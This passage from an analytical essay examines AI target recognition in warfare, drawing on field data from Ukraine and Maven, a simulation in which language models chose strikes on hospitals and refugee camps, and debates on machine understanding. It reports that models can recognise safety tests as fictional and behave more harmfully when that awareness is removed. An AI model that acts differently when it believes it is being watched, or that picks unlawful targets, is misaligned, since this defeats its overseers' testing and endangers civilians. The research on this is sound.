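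The second factor, the chance that an object of the detected type is a valid target, depends on context. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed rocket launchers. If one launcher in ten in the area belongs to the drone's own side, a score of 0.94 gives about an 85% chance that the object is an enemy launcher, without accounting for a ceasefire or a surrendering crew. For ordinary vehicles, the second factor matters far more than the first. A detector may identify a pickup with 99% confidence, but if one pickup in twenty carries fighters, the chance that this one does is about 5%. Raising the detector's confidence to 100% would barely change that figure.

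A 2019 strike in Syria may be an example. According to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, which summarises an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, Maven's software detected a vehicle during the American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. A ground commander then called in an attack. A farm labourer in the vehicle lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it.

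### Where recognition fails

A network learns whatever separates the labelled classes in its training images, and developers cannot easily tell in advance which differences it will use.

The most general failure comes from conditions unlike the training data. A network trained on tanks in dry, open country has learned to use the contrast between steel and sand. Snow changes the vehicle's background, outline and heat at once. People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, but an analyst who has never seen a tank in snow usually knows that the image is hard to judge. A network whose confidence scores have not been corrected can score a wrong answer as highly as a right one.

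Recognition can also fail when a weapon is used somewhere unlike the places where its training examples were collected. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, on Ukraine's Hornet drones. Their developers trained them on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment, and Ukraine has used them against supply vehicles on the roads to Crimea, more than 100 miles away. Few civilians drive near the front, but most lorries on a main road far behind it may well be civilian. A network learns to ignore civilian lorries only if its training data included many of them, labelled as non-targets.

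Concealment hides the features a machine uses to recognise a target, and a decoy imitates them. The 2013 article notes that British teenagers defeated surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Camouflage nets, mud and tarpaulins work in a similar way against a vehicle detector. An inflatable tank with a heater inside can match a target profile better than a real tank under a net. These methods can waste munitions, but the greater danger is that fighters who know a drone looks for military vehicles have a reason to move into civilian ones. The drone's users then have a reason to widen the profile to include civilian vehicles.

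A detector can have high average accuracy and still misidentify rare objects. If one vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, a detector that labels every ambulance as a military lorry can still label 99.8% of vehicles correctly. Much of what the law protects is rare in military footage, including people surrendering, the wounded, and clinics in requisitioned buildings. Developers can collect extra examples of the rare cases they anticipate, but the detector may still fail on others.

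Some cues work only in the training data. If most pictures of launchers come from videos of launchers being fired, a network may learn smoke or scorched ground along with the launcher. It will then do very well on test images from the same videos and badly on a launcher parked in a barn. People rely on such cues too. American soldiers in Afghanistan once thought a group of women cutting grass were men, partly because the women were not wearing their headscarves. They were using them to carry the grass. A network that had learned to recognise Afghan women by their headscarves would have made the same mistake.

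Testers can find false cues only by testing in conditions that the developers did not use. Holding back some of the original footage for the test is cheaper, but that footage contains the same false cues, so the test does not reveal them.

### What the field figures measure

The most specific recent numbers come from Ukraine. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Small attack drones flown by hand through a video link hit their targets 10% to 20% of the time. When software steered the last stretch, the rate rose to 70% to 80%, and units needed one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. These figures are at least consistent, since a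 drone that hits 10% to 20% of the time needs five to ten attempts on average, and one that hits 75% of the time needs 1.3.

These are estimates from people who use or sell the systems, so they are weaker evidence than a trial. Units may also have saved the better drones for easier targets. But CSIS gives a plausible explanation for the improvement. Jamming often cuts the video link as the drone descends, and the software needs neither the link nor a skilled pilot. The improvement therefore comes mostly from keeping track of the target. It is weak evidence about how well the software recognises targets, and no evidence about whether the pilot chose a valid one. By November 2026, according to Mother Jones, software was taking over many drones in this war for their last 500 metres.

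CSIS also reports that the distance at which software recognises targets grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. The models classify targets as tanks, artillery, vehicles or infantry. Developers also designed them to spot decoys and camouflage, but the summary gives no error rate for this. It gives a "false alarm rate" of 1.6% for Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones by their sound from up to 4.8 kilometres away. That could mean that 1.6% of its alarms are false, or that it raises an alarm for 1.6% of harmless sounds. The second measure would be much less useful for judging how far to trust an alarm.

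Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a more controlled test, run in September 2026 by the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, a government technology programme. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies that took part passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts. The ministry called this the first large-scale test of automatic guidance with a single scenario and clear criteria. It also reported that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, and that a person decides when to use the function.

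Requiring two hits in three attempts is a lenient standard. If a drone's true chance of hitting is *p*, its maker passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits 50% of the time passes 50% of tests, and one that hits 70% of the time passes 78%. If all seven products were equally good, six passes would fit a hit rate of about 76%, close to the CSIS figure. But seven companies with three attempts each are too small a sample to estimate the rate precisely.

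The ministry did not describe any civilian car or friendly vehicle in the test that a drone should have left alone. A module that locked on to the first moving object it detected could have passed. The test was suitable for a buyer of guidance modules, but a trial without invalid targets cannot measure a false-alarm rate.

It is also unclear how much weapons now select targets on their own. CSIS found no weapon in use in Ukraine that independently finds, selects and attacks targets. But Brown says Ukraine launches Hornet drones towards a rough area and software directs them on to military targets "as they find them", which seems to fit that description. The Hornet may have come into wide use after the CSIS interviews, or CSIS may be using a stricter definition.

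### Maven's record

The public figures for Maven, the Pentagon's system, are older. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first version identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. According to a comparison that circulated in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps, and did worse outside the desert landscapes that dominated its training data.

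Neither figure shows how well the system in use today performs. Comparing them also doesn't show whether Maven got better or worse in between, because the objects, sensors and landscapes may have differed, and neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon and the contractor Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war with Iran, where American forces were by then attacking 300 to 500 targets a day.

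Some researchers, lacking test results, have looked at outcomes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017. It recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after.

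Most of that increase came from the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The rate also rose by about a third, to 0.52, and the share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had until then required "near certainty", so looser rules alone could explain the higher rate. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures are therefore evidence against any claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia visibly safer for civilians, but they cannot establish that it made them more dangerous.

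### Language models choosing from a list of targets

Newer systems add a language model, which works with text, to the software that works with images. Newsmax reports that Maven's users could ask it questions in ordinary language through Anthropic's model Claude, under an arrangement that was about to end. Unlike an image detector, a language model can, for example, combine a report about a building with a rule about hospitals. Researchers have begun to test whether the targets that language models propose are lawful.

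*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) placed three models in a simulated air war. Each run lasted 14 turns and had six imaginary nations, all controlled by copies of the same model. In every turn, each nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets such as an airbase, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge or a power station, and five on civilian targets (a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city). Each model played 30 runs, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

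Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets in each run. He assigned each of these strikes an expected number of civilian deaths, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, by averaging the deaths from three historical attacks of the same kind. He used these figures to calculate the average harm of the strikes a model chose and to find the worst single strike in each run.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
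|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant only between Llama and Gemini. The models did not differ measurably in dual-use strikes, which may be lawful. The average expected harm of a civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns of the simulated crisis to 27.7 in the last five.

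Six nations each choose three actions in each of 14 turns, which makes 252 choices in a run. Picking at random from the list would produce 42 civilian strikes, so even Llama chose them far less often than it would have by chance. The list labelled the options plainly, so no model had to work out from a blurred image whether a building was a hospital. The result therefore shows that a system may have the correct class in front of it and still select a target that the law forbids, which better recognition would not fix.

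As Drinkall accepts, it is doubtful how far this carries over to a real headquarters. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and he tested few variations of the instructions. Some nations were cast as "revisionist" states, so a model may have chosen unlawful strikes because it was playing an aggressor. The study also had no human comparison. Officers in the same game might have struck no hospitals, or they might also have treated it as a game.

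The makers of all three models have since released successors, which Drinkall's results do not cover. The figures are best read as evidence that models can differ widely under identical conditions, so a military would have to test the particular model it means to use.

Drinkall also describes a method from Mavi and colleagues (2025), who gave models openly unlawful orders and recorded whether they refused. He objects that refusing flagrant orders shows little about how a model would handle less obvious cases. Neither design is much like an operator's work. For a closer test, a tester could give a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, a drone's image of a man beside a road with an object on his shoulder, along with the available reports, and ask whether the law permits an attack. The tester would then change one fact in the reports at a time, such as whether the man belongs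 to an armed group or has surrendered, and keep the image the same. A model that relied only on the object would give the same answer every time.

### Frightened soldiers and tireless machines

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller list the six reasons he gave in 2013. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire while it gathers more information, even if this leads to its destruction. It will have better sensors than human eyes. It feels no fear, hatred or exhaustion. It does not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to dismiss whatever contradicts one's expectations. It can combine information from more sources, and do so faster, than a human can. In a mixed team, it could report violations by the humans.

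People do fail in the ways that Arkin describes. The soldiers who saw the women cutting grass were in an area where Americans had been attacked before. They mistook the women's sickles for guns, killing one woman and injuring four others. The group included children as young as six. Trabucco and Heller also cite a 2012 experiment by Witt and Brockmole, in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in the hands of others. By one estimate they quote, misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan.

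However, some of Arkin's reasons support remote weapons in general, not autonomous ones in particular. The Predator crew watching Uruzgan from Nevada was in no danger either, and still convinced itself that it was seeing an attack. A network has no conscious expectations, but if most of the vehicles in its training images were military, its weights will be biased towards that answer in doubtful cases, with much the same effect. This weakens Trabucco and Heller's argument that a machine will not assume a vehicle is military just because it expects to find the enemy.

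The British roboticist Noel Sharkey gave three reasons for the opposite view. Sensors might show that something is a human but little else. The law, as Suchman also argues, does not define civilians in a way that a programmer could use. And distinction requires common sense, which may be beyond any practical amount of computing. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* makes the same case, and predicts that robots might manage limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years.

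Sharkey's first reason is much weaker now, 13 years later, because cheap drones can identify types of vehicle from a kilometre away. The second reason still applies to any machine that works from a fixed profile. A system that learns from examples instead needs correct legal labels, which someone with the full context would have to supply. The third reason is a conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted, and the 2013 article bases it on the lack of evidence to the contrary at the time.

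The legal scholar Elliot Winter divides the task into observation, recognition and judgement. He accepts that machines have had real success at the first two but finds them still behind people at judgement. An example from Trabucco and Heller shows how these stages differ. A civilian truck loaded with building supplies is parked where enemy forces operate. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that its load is not ammunition. In good conditions, software can now identify vehicles, and trucks among them, well. Markings and paint may help show that the truck is civilian. But the image may contain no evidence of what the truck is carrying, and in that case a person looking at the same image would be no better off.

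Trabucco and Heller reply to Winter that people may be no better at judgement than machines, and that human limits will persist while machines improve. They also argue that a military could restrict autonomous weapons to categories that are targetable without question. That would remove many of the hard cases but not all, because the crew of a targetable tank can still surrender. In their view, a machine need only recognise a white flag or raised hands, since the law requires a clear expression of intent to surrender. This is plausible for a soldier standing in the open, but surrender is harder to recognise when soldiers are inside a vehicle, or when someone waves a shirt because he has nothing white.

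A direct comparison would settle the dispute. Soldiers and machines would judge the same scenes, with the same reports and maps, after lawyers who knew all the facts had decided each target's status. Many of the targets would have to be invalid. Some scenes would come from places and seasons the developers had never used, and some would contain people trying to deceive. One group of soldiers would have to be tired and under pressure, since Arkin's claim is about people in that state, and a second group should work from a safe control room. The test would also have to be large. If soldiers wrongly attacked 2% of invalid targets and machines 1%, testers would need about 2,300 invalid targets per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

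In 2022, Trabucco and Heller found no systematic comparison of people and machines on the law of war. The later figures from Ukraine and from Drinkall's simulation do not provide one, and the old comparison between Maven and army analysts scored how well each named objects, not how well they judged the objects' legal status. Trabucco and Heller want researchers to map the situations in which people or machines do better, and do not expect either to do better in all of them. Software might well be safer than a frightened gunner at telling a sickle from a rifle at dusk, but worse than an analyst who knows the district at working out why five women are in a field.

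## Whether computers can grasp what the information means

In 2006, Draper and colleagues wrote that computers cannot comprehend information in human cognitive terms. They had in mind tasks like working out why five women are in a field. People who repeat their statement may mean that a computer never understands anything, however well it performs, or that today's computers do badly at tasks that call for understanding. They may also mean that a computer cannot be a moral agent, someone who can deserve praise or blame, and so cannot be responsible for a decision to kill.

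The claims that a computer understands, that it is competent, and that it can answer for a decision each need their own evidence. Whether it understands depends on what understanding is, and a test score cannot settle that until people agree on what the test measures. Testing can show whether it is competent, though the result can change with the next model. Whether it can answer for a decision depends on what makes blame appropriate.

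Understanding, competence and answerability often occur without one another. A pocket calculator divides better than most people, but few would say that it understands numbers. A ten-year-old understands what a gun does, but courts do not hold children answerable as they do adults. An officer who misreads a map and gives an order based on that misreading is answerable for the order, even though he acted incompetently.

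Researchers can test for the abilities that Draper and colleagues gave as examples, such as judging consequences. But no test of the computers of 2006 could have shown that the limit was fundamental. Others have argued on philosophical grounds that it is.

### A red diamond on the map

On American military displays, a red diamond marks something hostile. The Australian defence researcher Patrick Hew, in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, explains how such symbols differ from video. A video camera shows an operator roughly what she would see if she stood where the camera is. With radar, an algorithm infers that an object exists when the returning energy is concentrated enough in space, time and frequency, and the display shows the commander a symbol for the inferred object.

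Suppose the diamond stands for the lorry behind the barn. To the commander, it means that people there may try to kill her soldiers and that she may be allowed to attack them first. She also assumes that the people in the lorry could surrender, and that whoever placed the diamond had reasons for it but may have been wrong. If she learns that the report came from an informant who has lied before, she starts to doubt the marking.

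Ordinary mapping software stores a record for each object, with a position, a time, a source and a code for the object's identity. If the code is "hostile", the program draws the object as a red diamond, adds the record to a list of possible targets, and sounds an alarm when the object comes within a set distance of friendly troops. A programmer could replace "hostile" with "Q7" throughout the program, and it would run exactly as before.

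### The Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle based his best-known argument on the same observation, that a program responds only to the form of its symbols. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this.

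Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He identifies the characters by shape alone and uses the rules to choose which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. The people outside call one batch a story and another a set of questions about it, but he doesn't know this. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

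This conclusion is narrower than the claim that machines cannot understand. Searle thought it obvious that a machine could think, because brains are machines. He also thought an artificial machine could think if it duplicated the brain's power to cause mental states. He thought experiments would have to determine whether materials other than nerve cells have that power.

Searle's Chinese Room argument also assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Even if he is right, software might still tell an irrigation pipe from a launcher. Anyone who cites the argument to show that machines will choose targets badly would also need to show that performance without understanding eventually breaks down, and only tests can support that claim.

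Searle's critics most often gave what he called the systems reply. They argued that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Searle added that if processing inputs were enough for understanding, a stomach, which also processes inputs, would understand too.

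The computer scientist John McCarthy defended the systems reply. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he gave the name Mr Hyde to the man and Dr Jekyll to the process the man carries out in his head. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese. McCarthy argued that Jekyll does, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

In a simpler case, someone who works through a good chess program by hand, without knowing that the symbols stand for moves, will beat strong players. The process plays chess well although the person carrying it out cannot play. Searle could reply that playing is behaviour and understanding is something more. But he still needs a reason to conclude that nothing here understands from the fact that the man does not, and the reason he gives is mostly that the alternative seems absurd. McCarthy has not shown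 that Jekyll understands, because so much depends on conditions he does not specify.

Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to the world. Searle first pointed out that they were conceding that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where he would still be matching Chinese characters by shape, even if the ones he received happened to come from the camera and the ones he handed out happened to move the arms.

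Searle's argument establishes that good answers alone do not prove understanding. How much more it establishes depends on whether one accepts functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies as the argument's target. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, whatever the system is made of. They can ask how closely a system's use of "hostile" matches a commander's. The mapping software uses the code in only three ways. A system that also lowered its confidence in the marking when the informant proved unreliable, and withdrew it when the crew surrendered, would come much closer. Searle would deny that such a system had even begun to understand.

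### Connecting the symbol to the lorry

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad recast the problem as one of symbol grounding, or how a symbol connects to the thing in the world it stands for. He compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more definitions. A database might similarly define "hostile" as "belonging to an enemy force" and "enemy force" as a list of units marked hostile. Harnad concluded that if symbols are connected only to other symbols, their meaning comes entirely from the people who read them.

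As a remedy, he proposed that the basic symbols name categories the system could pick out from its sensors, and he suggested neural networks for learning these categories. The system could then build other symbols from the basic ones. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, once told that a zebra is a striped horse, will recognise the first zebra she sees.

A target detector does part of what Harnad asked for, because its training links the word "lorry" to how lorries look. Searle's answer to the robot argument also applies to the detector, so anyone who accepts that answer will conclude that the detector doesn't grasp meaning. For everyone else, the harder problem is that no sensor can detect hostility. A person learns what makes a force hostile through many other concepts, such as orders, allegiance and declarations of war. A machine would have to build the concept from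 others in the same way, as Harnad builds "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes", and most of those concepts would be about what people have said and agreed.

A symbol can also lose its grounding. If the tracking software switches from the lorry to a similar one at a crossroads, the diamond still moves smoothly along the road but now represents someone else's vehicle. The commander understands the symbol, but that does not help her unless she can check which vehicle it represents.

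### What changes when a ceasefire begins

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, while trying to describe actions in formal logic. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then makes a call. To show that this will work, a program has to establish that he still has the telephone after looking up the number, which it can do only if the programmer has included a statement to that effect. With *m* kinds of action and *n* kinds of fact that can change, the programmer may need as many as *mn* such statements. A military map with 200 kinds of event and 1,000 kinds of fact could need 200,000, nearly all of them recording that something stays the same.

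In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that the obvious remedy, a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them, is harder to express in formal logic than it looks. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. The victim should die, but the logics they examined also allowed a story in which the gun became unloaded for no reason during the wait, because that story contained no more changes than the expected one. Logicians have since found ways to rule out such stories, and for many formal systems the original problem is solved.

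Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor were interested in a broader version, about how a system finds the stored facts that matter to a new fact without checking them all. Suppose a ceasefire begins at noon. The lorry is still there and still belongs to the enemy, so the red diamond is still correct, but the operator may no longer attack it. The ceasefire may also affect the plan to jam the enemy's radios, but not the plan to refuel the aircraft. A database will change only the entries that somebody thought to link to ceasefires.

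Sceptics argue that intelligent action requires picking out what is relevant. Almost any fact can be relevant to almost any other, depending on the situation, so nobody can list the connections in advance. They conclude that a program that works through stored statements must either examine all of them, which takes too long, or rely on an incomplete list.

The strongest reply to this argument is that a neural network does not work through stored statements in this way. After training, each part of the input can influence how the network processes the rest. A current language model that receives the ceasefire order along with the target list can usually report that the attack is off, although nobody wrote it a rule about ceasefires. So the argument does not prove that learned systems cannot pick out what is relevant. If the standard is perfection, the argument also applies to humans, since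 the Predator crew over Uruzgan had the message that the convoy was leaving the area and never passed it on.

The remaining problem is reliability. A model picks out relevant facts based on patterns learned in training, and it may mishandle an unusual fact without any outward sign. For example, an order that suspends attacks only on vehicles carrying a certain flag might be in the model's input but have no effect on its answer. Testers can look for such failures by changing one fact at a time, but they cannot test every fact.

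### Skill that nobody wrote down

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised artificial intelligence from the 1960s onwards, most fully in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that skilled people see straight away which parts of a scene matter, rather than starting from neutral facts and applying rules to them. They can do this because they have bodies and needs and grew up among other people. A programmer who tried to write this background down as facts would meet the same regress that Suchman later found in applying the law of war. Dreyfus concluded that no program made of facts and rules could match human skill.

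Dreyfus and his brother Stuart developed part of this account in research for the U.S. Air Force. In one of their examples, instructors taught trainee pilots to look at their instruments in a fixed order. Psychologists recorded the instructors' own eye movements and found that the instructors did not follow this order themselves.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was criticising, which never acquired much common sense. He later accepted that a neural network is not made of facts and rules, but he objected that it may not generalise from its examples as we do unless it shares our needs and bodies. He and his brother illustrated this with a story they called a legend, in which an army network seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees but had learned to tell apart the light on different days. Nobody has shown that this happened, though networks do learn false cues of this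 kind.

Systems without bodies have since learned far more from text and images than one would expect from Dreyfus's account. And if being physically present matters, remote operators are at a disadvantage too. The crew in Nevada had human bodies and a human upbringing, but they had no experience of life in Uruzgan, and they took a dawn prayer as a sign of the Taliban.

The account can still help militaries decide how to use experienced people. If experts' skill goes beyond the rules they can state, an analyst may be right that a scene looks wrong before she can explain why. A procedure that required her to document a reason before anyone could pause the attack would waste some of what she knows.

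### Looking inside a language model

Language models revived the old dispute. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can manage small talk, but it cannot help when an islander facing a bear asks how to make a weapon from sticks.

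Critics answered that people wrote the text to describe the world, so its patterns carry much information about it. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Many models now train on images as well. Models also give usable advice about improvised weapons and bears, so the octopus example no longer predicts well where they will fail, though it is still relevant to whether success would amount to understanding.

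Both sides were arguing mainly from what models produce, evidence that Searle had already shown to be inconclusive. Researchers can now also examine and alter what happens between a model's input and its output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They measured, across a thousand texts, how small changes in the numbers inside a model's layers affect the words it later produces. This gave them a pattern of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. With these patterns they could see which words a model was disposed to produce, even when it did not produce them, and could swap one word's pattern for another's without changing anything else.

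Researchers asked a language model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that also required an unstated intermediate step, replacing the pattern produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

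Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the "ant" pattern simply contained some of the pattern for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language, then replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

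| Task | Answer before the exchange | Answer after it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Report whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The model used the pattern when it had to report the language or reason from it, but not when it continued the text. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain makes a small part of its information widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest of its processing is unconscious.

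These experiments count against the view that models only match words to words with nothing in between. The model inferred a concept nobody had mentioned, and its answer depended on that concept. For a functionalist, this is evidence that something in the model performs part of the function of understanding. Searle could accept every result and reply that the researchers swapped one uninterpreted pattern for another. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a separate article that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has such experience.

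The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the models, so outside scrutiny matters. Anthropic invited commentary from several experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the report was still changing during their exchanges with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions, which makes their role closer to peer review than to independent replication.

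The results are also less consistent than the best examples suggest. In one test, the researchers swapped concepts such as countries, months and animals, and checked whether the new concept carried over to different questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent. It did in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original concept was weakly present, which may mean the method misses some of what the model represents.

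Researchers could run the same experiment with a hostile marker by exchanging "hostile" for "neutral" inside a model that was reading a target list, then checking whether its answers changed about whom to attack, whom to warn and which road is safe. If only the answer about whom to attack changed, the model would be using the word much as the mapping software does. Nobody has reported such a test. The method would also show only which concepts are active, not how they fit together. If "hostile", "lorry" and "ambulance" were all active, researchers still could not tell which vehicle the model represented as hostile.

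When the researchers told models to ignore a concept, it became less active than when they told the models to think about it, but more active than when they didn't mention it. A model told to disregard a withdrawn report about the lorry might therefore still retain some trace of the report, though the study did not examine whether such traces affect targeting decisions.

The researchers also found patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" active inside models during some safety tests. Removing these patterns could bring out harmful behaviour the models had not otherwise shown. A model might therefore choose lawful targets in an obvious simulation but behave differently with real ones, so its test results would be a poor guide to its competence.

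### Who answers for a wrong marker

Even a model that understood everything on the map might not be responsible for its mistakes. Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, argues this without relying on any theory of understanding or consciousness. He starts with the example of a mousetrap, which acts without human intervention once somebody has set it. Nobody praises or blames the trap, because people supplied every rule it follows.

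He turns this into a general test. Let *S* be a system, *S*′ whatever supplied its rules, *S*″ whatever supplied the rules of *S*′, and so on. If every such chain reaches an outside human after a finite number of steps, *S* is not a moral agent, and those humans hold all the responsibility. In Hew's view, the test also rules out machine learning systems, because although such a system changes its own behaviour through experience, the program that makes the changes stays as a programmer wrote it. For a detector that marks lorries as hostile, the chain runs from the detector to its training program and then to the developers.

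A reviewer asked whether responsibility might dwindle if one machine built another, which built another, through many generations. Hew replies that if the last machine is a mousetrap, it is still only a mousetrap, however it was made. He also rejects the "responsibility gap" described by philosopher Andreas Matthias, who thought it unjust to blame people for what a learning machine did if they could not predict it. Hew answers that whoever chooses to build or use an unpredictable machine takes on responsibility for what it does.

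That reply is limited, because ruling out the machine as the culpable party does not guarantee that any person did something culpable. A commander may be responsible for using a detector, in the sense that she has to explain and repair what went wrong, without deserving blame for an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. Hew leaves open how to divide responsibility among designers, commanders and operators.

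The best objection to Hew's test is that it could rule out adults as moral agents, since parents and teachers supply many of their rules. Hew avoids this by proposing that an adult in her right mind supplies some of her own rules. But he gives little reason for treating her differently from a machine that learns from the results of its own actions, except that the machine's way of learning is fixed, and genes may fix much of how people learn too. The test also makes moral agency depend on a system's history. If two robots were identical, but one was built in a factory and the other somehow arose without human help, only the factory robot would fail.

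Other philosophers judge an agent by what it can do. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, requires an agent to have a physical body, adaptive learning, empathy in action and an orientation towards the good. Software that marks lorries on a map has no body, so it would fail her test. It would also fail Hew's, but a future robot might pass only one of the two.

Hew allowed that a neural network might supply its own rules if its units set the rules for one another, but not if people determined its weights by training. Developers still train current models. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. When they removed 63 ethics-related words from its internal workings, its score on a test of deception rose from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid part of the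 improvement. The principles affected what the model did, but by Hew's test it deserves no praise for them, because people chose them and trained them into it.

### Judgement that no algorithm can replace

Some writers argue that the decision to attack requires a kind of judgement that no algorithm can supply. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) tries to prove this mathematically for machines that infer moral principles from examples. He relies on the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. Passamonti concludes that machines that learn from examples in this way cannot reproduce human moral reasoning.

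Turing's result does not obviously apply to the operator's problem. It concerns all possible programs with unlimited time, whereas a military can give its software ten seconds and have it hold fire if it has no answer by then. People also make moral judgements, though no one has shown that they can solve the halting problem either.

A more common argument is based on the law. In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that the rules on distinction and proportionality implicitly require human judgement. Whether someone is taking part in hostilities, or whether the expected harm to bystanders is excessive, depends on details that nobody can list in advance. The law leaves these questions to the person facing the particular situation, whereas an algorithm applies decisions its makers made beforehand.

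If this is a claim about competence, the reply is the same as for the frame problem. A learned system does not need such a list, and only tests can show whether its answers are good enough.

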